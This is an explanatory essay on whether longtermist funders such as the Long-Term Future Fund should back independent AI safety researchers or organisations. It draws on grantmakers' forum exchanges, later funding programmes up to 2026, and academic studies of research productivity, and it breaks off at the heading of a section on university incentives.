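# Funding independent researchers or research organisations: the trade-off in longtermist grantmaking

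## The question and the funds that face it

Longtermist grantmaking means giving money to improve the long-run future, chiefly by reducing the risk of a global catastrophe such as a severe pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that money now pays for AI safety research, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing great harm. A funder can support an independent researcher, who lives on a grant and has no employer to direct or supervise the work or provide a workplace. The funder can also support an embedded researcher, who works at a university, non-profit institute or company.

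The choice depends largely on productivity, meaning the value of what a researcher produces in a year of work. Counting papers or posts does not measure this value, because one result that changes how other people work can be worth more than a dozen publications. Such a result is also much harder for a funder to predict. Most of the direct evidence on which setting makes people more productive is small-scale or informal, and in 2020 the managers of a fund that had backed many independent researchers publicly disagreed on the question.

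### The Long-Term Future Fund

That fund was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people trying to do the most good they can with their money and careers. EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that ran the LTFF, put its lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million when it closed in August 2026. The average grant was a little over $40,000.

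Members of the public could donate directly. Money also came from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* lists the LTFF as one of two channels through which its pooled fund for catastrophic risks had given since 2023. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder in the field and since renamed Coefficient Giving, also supported EA Funds, and the two had overlapping staff. In 2023 EA Funds announced that they would separate, and the LTFF's chair, who had taken a job at Open Philanthropy, planned to step down. Public donations alone were modest. In one appeal EA Funds sought about $2.7 million for the LTFF over six months, when it expected only about $720,000.

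In December 2020 five volunteers, Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, decided which grants the Long-Term Future Fund made. They explained their methods in a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). The managers scored each application from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact, and funded those that averaged at least 2.5. A manager who strongly favoured a grant could therefore get it funded even if colleagues were lukewarm, and managers who disagreed about independent researchers did not have to resolve that disagreement.

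All but one of the grants in the November 2020 round went to individuals. When a participant asked why, Habryka mainly pointed to other funders. Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, he said, and many donors disliked giving to individuals or very new groups because they often could not deduct the gift from their taxes. The Centre for Effective Altruism had a legal structure that avoided this problem. The managers also had wide networks and could quickly collect references on somebody with no track record. Judging organisations takes a somewhat different skill, which Habryka thought the team had less of. The budget was another constraint, since the LTFF was spending about $1.5 million a year and three grants of $500,000 to organisations would have used nearly all of it.

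Most of these reasons don't concern how well people work alone, so a manager could accept them all and still believe that the typical grantee would have done better in an institute. Habryka also thought that a lot of the intellectual work on the long-term future suited people on their own or in small teams, because many directions needed exploring and online forums already did some of what an organisation would do. But the LTFF's long list of individual grantees is weak evidence of what its managers believed about productivity. Habryka said that the LTFF would have given much more of its money to established organisations if Open Philanthropy and another large funder had not existed.

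### What an individual grant pays for

Individual grants buy quite different things, and the argument about settings bears on some of them far more than on others.

A project grant pays for one piece of research and ends when the work is done. Long-term independent work is closer to a career, in which the researcher applies for renewals, perhaps for years, and has no plan to join an organisation. The LTFF's renewals in late 2020 included grants to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk and was first funded in April 2019, and Joe Collman, who was first funded in November 2019. But Gleave expected most grants to end without renewal, since many paid for one-off projects or career changes. The bar for a renewal also tended to be higher than for a first grant, because the managers were willing to fund projects that would probably fail but did not want to fund one again after it clearly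 had.

A retraining grant pays someone's living costs while they move from one research field to another and learn the new one. It mainly produces a better-prepared person, so the research done during the grant year is a poor measure of its worth. A bridge grant supports someone until an organisation can hire them. Gleave had in mind people who did not quite meet the hiring standard yet but probably would within a few years. Employers are cautious about hiring because firing people hurts morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A period of funded work gives a risky candidate a portfolio to show them.

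When the LTFF began accepting applications at any time, EA Funds listed student scholarships among the things it would pay for, along with career exploration, teaching relief for academics and top-ups for badly paid ones, in amounts from $1,000 to $500,000 and sometimes more. A doctoral student has a supervisor and a department and so counts as embedded, but one participant in the 2020 session argued that someone working on AI safety in an ordinary doctoral programme is in effect an independent researcher. Such a student's supervisor may indeed be of little help with the topic. Gleave, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, later recommended the degree by default to most people entering the field, arguing that it has a better track record than most alternatives.

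A grant to an individual doesn't have to create an independent researcher, because it can top up what an employer already pays. Gleave's rule of thumb was that if he would happily pay someone $Y a year to do a piece of work independently, and an employer already pays them $X to do it, he should be willing to pay the difference, $Y − $X, given a good plan for the money. To use invented figures, a researcher he would fund at $90,000 could ask for $30,000 if a university already paid them $60,000. The rule assumes that the work stays the same whoever pays for it, which is false when the setting changes the work.

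Host institutes also complicate the distinction between independent researchers and organisations. They administer grants for researchers who otherwise work on their own, or formally employ them. Participants in the 2020 session named the Ronin Institute, IGDORE and Theiss as examples. Some funders can pay only institutions, and some researchers want an employer for health cover or welfare benefits. Because the host does not direct the research, its researchers still count as independent for the purposes of this dispute.

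The Long-Term Future Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimated that $1 million bought roughly ten person-years, divided between career transitions and independent research. At about $100,000 a person-year, a funder who is wrong about one project grant loses little. But with long-term independent work, a mistake about whether someone should work independently or in an organisation can compound. A bridge grant is already meant to take someone into an organisation, so the remaining doubt is whether they will get there.

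### The exchange of December 2020

During the session, which ran from 4 to 7 December, somebody asked what research would help the LTFF make better funding decisions. Gleave, an AI researcher, replied that he would like to understand the trade-off between independent and established researchers. He suspected that most independent researchers would be more productive at organisations, although many could not join one because of geography or because organisations had no room. He therefore set "a bit of a higher bar" for independent research. He added that some of his fellow managers disagreed and thought independent researchers tended to be more productive, for instance because of bad incentives in academic and industry labs.

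He offered no data. He hoped someone would pull together existing work, such as case studies of major breakthroughs and research on incentives in academic funding. Even then, he thought there would probably be no definitive answer and he would have to trust that person's judgement.

Gleave was firmer in other answers. He thought it was hard for people to do great work independently, and before funding it he wanted "a compelling case" that no organisation would make a good home for the applicant. He liked bridge grants but did not want a large fraction of the field to work alone for the long term, because he saw huge advantages in the structure and mentorship of an organisation. If organisations were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow faster. He said that flourishing communities among independent researchers would change his mind. A participant replied that this had in a sense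 already happened, since the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had had no AI safety mentors and independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders ever did.

Gleave did not name the colleagues who blamed incentives. Bergal, writing for herself, gave a different reason for her excitement about independent work. She agreed with a participant that there were too few openings in AI safety, so failing to get a job there was not a strong sign that a person would have done badly in one. Gleave largely agreed, and said he often saw extremely talented people turned down for doctoral places they would have won a few years earlier. The two managers' views were therefore closer than they appear in the exchange. A shortage of posts is a reason to fund people outside organisations even if they would all do better inside one.

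Gleave's word "bar" is also ambiguous. A bar is usually the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. An evidence requirement is how strong an application must look before the funder believes it clears that bar. A funder can hold everyone to the same bar and still ask some applicants for more proof. Gleave's wish for a compelling case that no organisation would be suitable sounds more like an evidence requirement, and his remark about a higher bar could mean either.

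### Three comparisons under one dispute

The bigger problem is that the two camps were not always comparing the same things. When Gleave wrote that most independent researchers would be more productive at organisations, he was comparing the same person in two settings. The opposing claim, as he reported it, was that independent researchers "tend to be more productive", which reads most naturally as a comparison between the average independent researcher and the average researcher at an organisation. A funding bar is a rule for spending, so it concerns what the next dollar would buy if it went to a person working alone rather than to an organisation.

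An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Fay asks for $100,000 to work alone for a year. She would produce 5 units of value on her own and 7 at an institute, where she would have a supervisor. The two independent researchers already in the field, Ana and Ben, are exceptionally able and produce 8 units each. The institute's three staff produce 4, 6 and 8 units, an average of 6. An additional post there costs $200,000 a year, which covers a salary, overheads and a supervisor's time. Whoever fills it would produce 7 units and would otherwise contribute nothing to the field. Another donor is willing to pay half, so $100,000 towards the post buys 3.5 units.

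| Comparison | Independent | At the institute | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay in each setting | 5 | 7 | Institute |
| Average researcher now in each setting | 8 | 6 | Independent |
| Next $100,000, if Fay would otherwise leave the field | 5 | 3.5 | Independent |
| Next $100,000, if Fay would otherwise take a vacant, funded post at the institute | −2 | 3.5 | Institute |

The averages favour independence only because Ana and Ben are so good. Perhaps they cannot move to the institute's city but would each produce 10 units if they could. The institute would then raise every independent's output, even though the independents would still have the higher average. Someone who looked only at the averages would draw the wrong conclusion about Fay.

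The last two rows differ in the counterfactual, which is what the applicant, and any job she would have taken, would have produced without the grant. Fay's ability and the institute's quality are the same in both. If Fay would have left the field, the grant adds the 5 units she produces. If it draws her away from a post where she would have produced 7, and that post stays empty, the field is 2 units worse off. If a runner-up who produces 6 units fills the post, the net gain is 5 − 7 + 6 = 4 units, and the grant to Fay is again the better use of the money.

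Even if Gleave is right that people do better inside organisations, that alone doesn't justify a higher bar for independent applicants. He would also need to know what a place in an organisation costs, whether one is open to the applicant, and who would take it otherwise. The opposing managers' argument has the same gap. Even if bad incentives in universities and companies lower the value of embedded work in general, a particular institute might still be the best use of the next dollar.

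The comparisons also need different evidence. A funder can roughly estimate the averages from what past grantees and staff researchers have produced. No one can observe Fay in both settings in the same year, so the same-person comparison has to rely on people who moved from one to the other, or on reasoning about the effects of supervision and colleagues. The next-dollar comparison depends on vacancies and prices, which change over time and may have changed a good deal since 2020.

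### Who pays individuals now

The LTFF no longer exists. Its giving had already fallen from around $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, and its publicly recorded grants from between 100 and 200 a year to 20, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the online grant platform Manifund.

In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, gave the reasons for closing it. Few others made AI safety grants when the LTFF started, but by 2026 several funders ran high-volume programmes. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Some of the grants Parikh was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to fit the Centre's constraints. He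 called this trade-off reasonable for the Centre but not one he wanted to make. In 2020, by contrast, Habryka had counted the Centre's ability to pay individuals among the fund's advantages. Parikh and his colleagues chose not to pass on the fund's name because they thought donors had trusted particular people's judgement.

About $3.7 million remained. Some $2.8 million of it goes to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, with the outgoing managers overseeing the choice. The other $0.9 million or so is a seed grant to a successor at EA Funds. Most of the larger share was to pass through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka announced in July 2026. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and funders choose which evaluators to follow and split the cost of the projects they agree on. Any non-profit, company or individual may apply, according to *Introducing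 Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026). As of 1 November, Lightcone Commons expected the first round to grant about $45 million from all its funders together, and it has since reported in *The commons without the tragedy* that the grants are decided.

The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched on 11 August 2026 under a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It offers early-stage grants to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects, typically of $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. Although individuals can apply, Lundin's case for the fund leans towards organisations. He expects a great deal of new philanthropic money from people who have grown rich on AI, and thinks the field has plenty of schemes for training people but too few organisations that can hire them. On this view, a small first grant is valuable largely because the project it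 funds may grow into an institute. That would add to the field's absorptive capacity, meaning the number of new researchers its organisations can take on and still supervise well. By 1 November the fund had not published any of its grants.

Other funders pay individuals as well. The table follows Manifund's descriptions as of that date.

| Funder | What an individual can apply for | Size of grant |
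|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | A move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity; quick grants for projects, events and travel | Up to $200,000 for a move; up to $20,000 for quick grants |
| Manifund | Any proposal the applicant is willing to post in public | Up to $500,000 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, Berlin | Work at any career stage, from initial research to building an organisation | Not published; €50 million in all over three to seven years |
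| ILIAD | Research projects on the foundations of AI alignment, including by people outside academic careers | Not published |

BlueDot has become the main source of funding for people changing careers. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its own career development and transition programme over to BlueDot, and Manifund counted 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them from 2026. The average grant is about $7,200, whereas Open Philanthropy, by Habryka's account, very rarely made grants below about $300,000 in 2020. Some other new funding excludes people working alone. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, launched a $5 million safety fund in September that pays only the researcher's institution, and the American government's AI Forge programme funds research led by universities.

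The gap that Habryka described in 2020 has therefore partly closed, most clearly for retraining and small projects. Long-term independent work, the kind Gleave was hesitant about, is less well served. Researchers doing it can apply to Lightcone Commons, Manifund, GTR or ILIAD, but according to Manifund's descriptions, none of these advertises open-ended support for a researcher who intends to stay independent.

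## What a research organisation adds to a researcher's output

The staff of Rethink Priorities, a non-profit that does research for donors and charities in the effective altruism movement, gave their view of this trade-off a year before the LTFF's managers disagreed in public about independent researchers. In December 2019, one of its two lead researchers, Wildeford (2019), invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to question its team of ten in *We're rethink priorities. AMA*. One reader asked when a funder should pay an organisation like theirs to employ a researcher, and when it should give the money directly to the researcher, as EA Funds did.

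### The Rethink Priorities exchange

One staff member replied that their research would be worse if they worked alone. They drew on their colleagues' knowledge and skills, could count on good feedback from at least half a dozen people, and could usually find help when they got stuck. They said they lost some independence but thought the guidance more than made up for it. They expected researchers at organisations like Rethink Priorities to be "much more productive than independent researchers" in most cases.

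Another person thought employees could change their plans more easily than researchers on project grants, who they imagined would have to stay with one topic and finish by a set date. An employee can drop a topic that turns out to be intractable, widen it, or turn it into something else. Such changes were common at Rethink Priorities, because researchers learned which directions were promising only by working on them. A reader answered that funders could write grants that allow large changes of plan. That would remove most of this advantage, since it comes from the contract rather than from having colleagues.

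Other replies were more tentative. One person thought a team with a shared chat channel probably held people to account better than a funder did, but said they knew little about how funders dealt with independent researchers. They also thought people funded by the same grantmaker might form a cohort of their own if they had a way to talk to each other. Someone else cited a literature review on unusually inventive research teams, which recommended freeing researchers from trivial and bureaucratic tasks. An early-career researcher said it would be very difficult to improve without experienced colleagues. This person probably wouldn't have been a researcher at all outside an organisation, because of the running costs, the financial risk and the effect on their well-being.

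The staff were judging their own employer, and the post that opened the session also asked for donations and said that Rethink Priorities had the managers and candidates to grow quickly with more money. Both are reasons to discount the answers somewhat, though they could still be true.

Another weakness is that few of the staff seem to have wanted to do independent research. When another reader asked what they would do if they didn't work there, nine answered. Only Wildeford mentioned independent research, which he would have combined with his job in data science. The others mostly named other charities, academic posts or ordinary jobs. People who join a team probably gain more from one than people who prefer to work alone, so what the staff said about themselves may not apply to the typical independent researcher. The staff were also a small group, and the organisation spent 80% of its time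 on animal welfare, where the research problems and the supply of outside experts differ from those in AI safety.

As described in the session, Rethink Priorities had no shared office, and its staff lived in many countries. They told each other each day what they were working on, commented on each other's drafts in shared documents, and held regular calls. This is useful to a funder because, if these people really were more productive, the cause was having a handful of colleagues who knew each other's work and expected to read it, not sharing a building.

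### Supervision and criticism

Supervision mainly changes what a researcher works on and when they give up on it. That matters a great deal in open-ended research, where a capable person can spend a year on an approach that somebody more experienced would have abandoned in a month. Linch (2022), in *As an independent researcher, what are the biggest bottlenecks*, asked Forum users what held them back, and Gavin Taylor, who was moving from biophysics into virology, named a lack of research oversight. He wanted a detached person to think about how to approach a problem and when to change direction, which he distinguished from checking that the work gets done. He had recently found this with a manager at Rethink Priorities, and in his experience universities did not always provide it.

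A grant can supply some supervision. In the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021), Adam Gleave explained why he supported a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Gleave was usually reluctant to fund long-term independent work, but Shimi had a doctorate and so needed less oversight, and he hoped to join an organisation once the pandemic eased. Shimi also had about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Gleave expected to give him accountability and an independent view of his work.

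An hour a week of a senior researcher's time would cost a funder little beside a $60,000 grant, but it is hard to find a senior researcher with an hour to spare. In the same report, Gleave treated mentorship as a major limit on the growth of AI safety, though it might ease as more experienced people took up academic posts. He estimated that students trained in a laboratory devoted to AI safety would save six months to a year that they would otherwise spend after graduating on reading and clarifying their ideas. He was comparing them with students trained in other laboratories, so the saving depends on supervisors who know the subject.

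Colleagues who criticise a researcher's work catch mistakes before they spread through a project, and supply facts that the researcher did not know to look for. Independent researchers can get some of this criticism by asking for it. Nuño Sempere, who used to work independently, told Linch that he should have started circulating drafts much sooner. An organisation adds the expectation that colleagues will read a draft, and read it again after the changes.

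But colleagues can only correct mistakes they can recognise. Derek Foster of Rethink Priorities said in the 2019 session that he had asked several academics to review his drafts. Some were very useful, but they had little time, and he often worried that he was making dumb mistakes or repeating existing work. He thought poor access to academic networks was perhaps his organisation's biggest weakness. His colleague David Moss disagreed about his own studies, because academics had reviewed them extensively and the methods were close to those of his university research. So the quality of criticism varied with the subject, even within one organisation of ten people.

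Asya Bergal drew a practical conclusion from this when she assessed Rethink Priorities for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021. Its longtermist research team was very new, consisted of two people and half of a third person's time, and proposed work on global security, forecasting and public opinion. Bergal thought about the application much as she would have thought about several independent researchers, because the topics had so little in common that the team might not have much to tell each other, even with a shared employer. The fund paid $70,000, a quarter of what the organisation had requested.

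### Accountability, administration and security

Working alone also affects whether people do the work they have chosen. David Manheim told Linch that this was the biggest problem for him, ahead of short-term funding, and that he built collaborations partly to stay motivated. Taylor found that he kept putting joint projects with academics in his former field ahead of his independent research. He thought the independent work was likely to have much more impact, but nobody was waiting for it, and dropping a joint project felt like breaking an academic norm. An employer solves this by having someone who expects the work. A funder can do something similar with regular calls or progress reports, although a funder with a hundred grantees will know each project much less well than a manager with five.

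Accountability doesn't help everyone. In *As an independent researcher, how do you stay or become motivated*, a companion question to the one about bottlenecks, Linch wrote that being in an institution seemed to help him but that he was sure many people were much more productive without one. Only a handful of people replied in these discussions, and none of them measured their output in both settings, so their answers are useful for identifying what can go wrong but are weak evidence of how often it does.

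Administrative help can be hard to buy separately, even though a grantee can hire a proofreader or an illustrator. Ben Harack's bottleneck was the work between research tasks, such as proofreading, formatting and drawing graphs, and he reported that hiring people to help had gone badly more often than not. A freelancer has to learn about the project before they can draw its graphs, and a small project may be over by then. Universities don't reliably solve this either. Taylor had never received organised help with editing or graphics as an academic, and Manheim agreed that universities often served students badly, although professors tended to have staff or grants to call on.

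Money can buy a researcher some extra working time without an organisation, but Gleave didn't know how much. The Long-Term Future Fund was topping up the income of a doctoral student at Oxford, who planned to spend the money on things such as a cleaner, home office equipment and meals that needed no cooking. Gleave guessed that $20,000 a year would free two to eight hours a week for productive work, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. For the median junior AI safety researcher, he would be very happy to pay $50 an hour and slightly in favour of paying $100, but would lean against paying $200. He thought the right price for a particular person could be four times higher or lower.

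Organisations save researchers time but also take some up. Universities require teaching, and *The Higher-Ed Organizational-Scholar Tension*, a review of research on academics' performance, reports that most studies link heavier teaching loads with lower output. At least one study found lower output only above 11 hours of teaching a week. Someone who leaves a university post for a grant might gain more from giving up a heavy teaching load than they lose in administrative support, but someone who leaves a research institute would not get this benefit.

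Job security changes which problems a researcher will take on. Someone who must apply for money again in eight months has a reason to choose work that will look finished by then. Sempere said that a long-term funding commitment would have been a relief. Security may also bring in people who would otherwise stay out of research, as the early-career member of the Rethink Priorities team said of themselves.

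A job at a small non-profit is only as secure as the non-profit itself. At the time of its session, Rethink Priorities had raised half of Wildeford's salary for the next two years and was looking for $1.79 million to cover its plans to the end of 2021. An organisation with several funders and projects can move staff to other projects when one source of money ends, which an individual cannot do. A funder can also provide security by making a longer grant, but it then loses the chance to stop paying early if the work goes badly.

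### Contact with the field

Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF in spring 2021, thought the largest pitfall of long-term independent research was that it could become detached from the actual concerns of its field. An isolated researcher can then work hard, finish everything and still produce almost nothing of value. Eth was writing about a grant to Tegan McCaslin for work on AI forecasting and strategy, and a contributor to the Forum's *Independent research* discussion page quotes the passage. He did not think this had happened to McCaslin, and credited her judgement and her knowledge of the relevant areas.

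Eth's other main worry was weak feedback, both on particular projects and on a person's skills as a researcher. Someone who hears little about their work may drift a long way from the most valuable questions before they notice, and the further they drift, the fewer people can give them useful feedback. Inside an organisation, a colleague asking over lunch what a result is for may be enough to stop this. But people in an organisation can also drift together, and academic or commercial incentives can pull a whole institute off course.

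He added that independent work often gets less attention than other work of the same quality because no organisation circulates it. He thought McCaslin's research had received less attention than it deserved, and suggested that she share more of her unfinished work, for instance on the Forum, so that more people could see it and give feedback.

This remedy costs nothing, but it depends on the audience rewarding good work. Sempere, in his reply to Linch, disliked that his weaker or less useful posts sometimes got more votes than his better ones. A researcher who follows votes will drift towards writing what readers enjoy. Comments from three people who might use the research are worth more than a large number of votes. A grant can help a researcher meet such people by paying for travel or a stay at an institute, but it can't make busy people take an interest.

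Reputation has the same limits. Manheim regretted having no institution to back and promote his independent work. Readers short of time are more likely to open a report from an institute whose earlier reports were good. For some audiences the effect is probably much larger. When Eth assessed the Legal Priorities Project, a young organisation that planned to influence policymakers through academic legal research, he gave weight to its staff's degrees because he thought policymakers and legal scholars took ideas more seriously from people with prestigious credentials. An affiliation may matter much more for advice to a government than for a mathematical result that anyone in the field can check. The Legal Priorities Project also shows that some reputation belongs to the person, so a known expert who leaves a university keeps some of it.

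### Computing power and access to AI models

Much AI safety research consists of experiments on AI models, which require computing power. Universities don't always have enough of it. When David Krueger set up an AI safety group at Cambridge in 2021, the laboratory he was joining had around two graphics processors (the chips used to train and run AI models) per student, scattered across many small machines. A student there told Gleave that the shortage limited which experiments people could run and wasted their time. The LTFF gave Krueger up to $200,000, partly to buy more computing power. It could equally have paid for an independent researcher to rent processors, so computing power is one of the easier advantages of an organisation to fund separately.

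Funding an independent researcher's computing is harder in practice than in principle, because somebody has to maintain the machines and large experiments cost far more than a salary. A laboratory can share equipment among people who need it at different times. An independent researcher who needs an expensive set of processors for two weeks must either predict this when applying or ask the funder for more money later.

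AI companies and their partners can give researchers access to advanced models that the public doesn't have. Anyone can pay to use a model that its developer sells to the public, or download one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and study its internals. But experiments on an unreleased model, or on the internals of a model whose weights are private, require the developer's permission, which an ordinary grant can't buy. Small non-profits and university departments also lack this permission unless they have an agreement with the developer. This access should count for a lot when a researcher's plan needs such a model, and for nothing when the plan is theoretical.

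### Separating the workplace from the people it hires

The evidence so far comes from what researchers and grantmakers say about their own experience. Social scientists have larger datasets, but good institutions hire good researchers, which makes it hard to measure what the institution itself adds. If the staff of a famous university publish twice as much as the staff of an obscure one, the famous university may have doubled their output, or it may only have hired people who would have published as much anywhere. A funder who mistakes selection for a workplace effect will pay to move people into organisations and get very little for it.

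*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) reports that US academics who trained abroad produce about 0.09 more papers a year in the most-cited 1% than their American-trained colleagues. Among academics at the same institution, in the same field and year and at the same rank, that gap shrinks by 96%, while the gap in total papers shrinks by only 22%, from 1.13 to 0.89 a year. Highly cited work is evidently associated with certain institutions, but the comparison doesn't show whether those institutions improve people's work or simply hire people whose work was already better.

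Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, tried to separate the two explanations. They followed 2,453 academics at all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada, then paired academics who were similar when hired but joined departments of different prestige. The members of each pair had trained at similarly prestigious places, had published about the same amount before being hired, and were matched on age, gender, postdoctoral training and the publishing habits of their subfield.

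In 194 such pairs, the person who went to the more prestigious department published on average 5.1 more papers over the next five years, and published more in 57.4% of the pairs. The average gain in citations was 344 but the median was 112, because a few very successful people account for much of the average. The researchers also matched 359 pairs who worked at similar places but had trained at different ones, and found that prestigious training made no detectable difference to the number of papers.

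Way and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap between departments. If prestigious departments picked more productive people, their recruits should already have published much more, but a department ten places higher in the ranking hired people with only 0.28 more papers over the previous five years. If high expectations pushed people to publish, new staff should have moved towards their department's typical output, but only 39.1% did. If prestigious departments got rid of less productive staff, they should have kept a smaller share of their staff, but departments at all levels kept similar proportions. By elimination, they concluded that something about the working environment helped people produce more.

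This is good evidence, but it isn't experimental, because these people weren't assigned to departments at random. A hiring committee reads letters of recommendation and meets the candidates, so it may recognise promise that a publication list doesn't reveal. Way and colleagues accept this, but reply that such promise should usually have shown in earlier papers. That is plausible for many people, though less convincing for someone who spent a doctorate on one difficult problem and had little to show for it until later.

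### What the better workplaces provided

What the better departments provided matters just as much to a funder. Way and colleagues found that academics published more in larger departments and in those with more doctoral students per member of staff, though the additional papers were not necessarily cited more. In a model that left out prestige, academics in departments with more administrators and support staff published less, which fits poorly with the idea that administrative support is one of the main things an organisation adds. These are correlations, however, and departments with many administrators may simply have many undergraduates to teach.

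Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) found in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* that academics at elite universities published more papers, largely because they led bigger research groups. They combined records on 78,802 academics at 262 American institutions, across 25 disciplines. They also compared matched pairs of mid-career researchers, 778 people in all, according to a summary in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023). In each pair, one researcher moved to a place with more paid research labour (doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on funded positions) and the other to a place with less. The effect of group size appeared mainly in disciplines where groups habitually publish together. The number of papers academics wrote without group members did not rise much with prestige, and neither did the output of the group members themselves.

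This makes the finding about workplaces much weaker support for a higher bar for independent applicants. A professor with six students will have their name on more papers than a professor with two, but the four extra students also cost money, and the extra papers are largely their work. Output per professor rises without any clear rise in output per person or per dollar. Most people who apply for a first research grant are also more like the students than the professor. If joining an elite group doesn't increase the number of papers its junior members write, the argument for placing a junior researcher in an organisation has to rest on the quality of their work or on what they learn there. Zhang and colleagues counted only papers, so both of these benefits could still be large.

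Evidence from Europe casts more doubt on whether workplaces matter. *The European research elite* (2025) compares highly productive academics with others across 11 countries, using their attitudes and behaviour as well as the features of their institutions. Institutional features were weak predictors of who was in the most productive group. The study links this to the older "sacred spark" idea that some people have a strong inner drive to do research and will do it wherever they are. The result cannot rule out workplace effects, because the survey compares different people and doesn't follow anyone from one institution to another. But it at least partly supports Gleave's opponents. If the best researchers depend least on their surroundings, a funder who can identify them need not worry much about where they work.

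### When colleagues disappear

Another way round the selection problem is to study researchers who lost a colleague for reasons unrelated to their own work, because a change in their output can then reasonably be attributed to the loss. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The fall was larger for those who worked on ideas close to the dead scientist's, while physical distance made less difference.

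Waldinger (2012), in *Peer Effects in Science*, studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and some departments lost outstanding people while others lost nobody. Waldinger found no evidence that losing colleagues in their own department, even very distinguished ones, made the scientists who remained less productive.

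Together, the two results suggest that established scientists benefit much more from particular people who think about the same problems than from having eminent colleagues nearby. Independent researchers can find such people without working near eminent colleagues. This gives some support to Gleave's remark that flourishing communities of independent researchers would change his mind. It also fits Bergal's treatment of a new team whose members had little in common.

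If a close and brilliant collaborator makes a researcher 5% to 8% more productive, a funder who pays about $100,000 for a year of that researcher's work and cares only about output per dollar should be willing to pay perhaps $5,000 to $8,000 a year more for the connection. Gleave would pay slightly more. He wrote in 2021 that he would prefer ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units to eleven who each produce one, because a larger field has to spend more effort on communication and a field's average quality affects who joins it. Even so, a benefit of this size wouldn't justify a post that costs twice as much as a grant.

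But the 5% to 8% does not measure the whole value of an organisation. The collaborators Azoulay and his co-authors studied lost one colleague but kept their laboratories, jobs and other colleagues. Someone who works alone may lack all of these. Waldinger's scientists had also finished their training. We can infer little from either result about a 24-year-old who has never completed a research project and does not yet know what a good one looks like. Supervision is likely to matter most for such applicants.

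### Working entirely alone

Among these studies, *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Singh and Fleming, 2010) comes closest to the comparison that a funder of independent researchers would want. Singh and Fleming examined more than half a million patented inventions and judged each by how often later patents cited it. They found that lone inventors were more likely to produce very poor inventions and less likely to produce breakthroughs, especially if they had no organisation behind them.

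They suggested that the difference arises because collaborators weed out bad ideas and people with different experience have more ideas to combine. The variety of experience in a team and the number of its outside contacts accounted for part of the difference. Variety did more to prevent poor inventions, while outside contacts mattered more for breakthroughs. This fits fairly well with what Eth and the independent researchers said about feedback and networks.

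Singh and Fleming's study still compares different people. An inventor may work alone because nobody wanted to employ them, or because the idea was too weak to attract a partner, and working alone would then be a result of the problem rather than its cause. The results are therefore more worrying than those of Way and colleagues for anyone who funds lone researchers, but weaker evidence that an organisation would have helped. They are also mostly about collaboration, so two independent researchers who write everything together avoid some of the disadvantage, while an employee who never talks to anyone does not.

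This research measures papers, citations and patents, which are poor proxies for the lower risk of catastrophe that a longtermist funder wants. A researcher who drifts into a busy but irrelevant corner of a field, the failure that Eth feared most, would look successful on all of these measures.

The people in the studies also differ from LTFF applicants. Way, Zhang, Waldinger and their colleagues compared one university environment with another, so everyone they followed had a salary and a department. Their studies can show whether a better institution helps more than a worse one, but the LTFF's managers disagreed about whether a modest institution helps more than none. To answer that, a funder would need to follow applicants of similar promise who narrowly won or missed a research post, and judge their work several years later without knowing who had been hired.

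## How academic and industry incentives can lower the value of research

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund could accept that colleagues, supervision and computing power all help researchers, and still prefer to fund people outside organisations. Gleave mentioned his fellow managers' reason only briefly, as bad incentives in academic and industry labs. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

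1. Universities and companies reward researchers for something other than what a longtermist funder wants.
2. Researchers respond to those rewards, above all when they choose what to work on.
3. Someone living on a grant faces weaker rewards of this kind, or rewards closer to the funder's goal.
4. An embedded researcher may therefore do more research than an independent one and still produce less of what the funder wants.

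Whether academic incentives outweigh the benefits of joining a university depends on the size of each. In an invented example, joining a university lets someone do 40% more research, but on their own they would spend 80% of their time on problems the funder cares about. The university is then the better place only if they spend at least 57% of their time there on those problems, since 1.4 × 57% is about 80%. If working alone reduced their output by only 8%, about as much as life scientists' output fell when an eminent collaborator died, the threshold would rise to about 74%.

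### What universities reward

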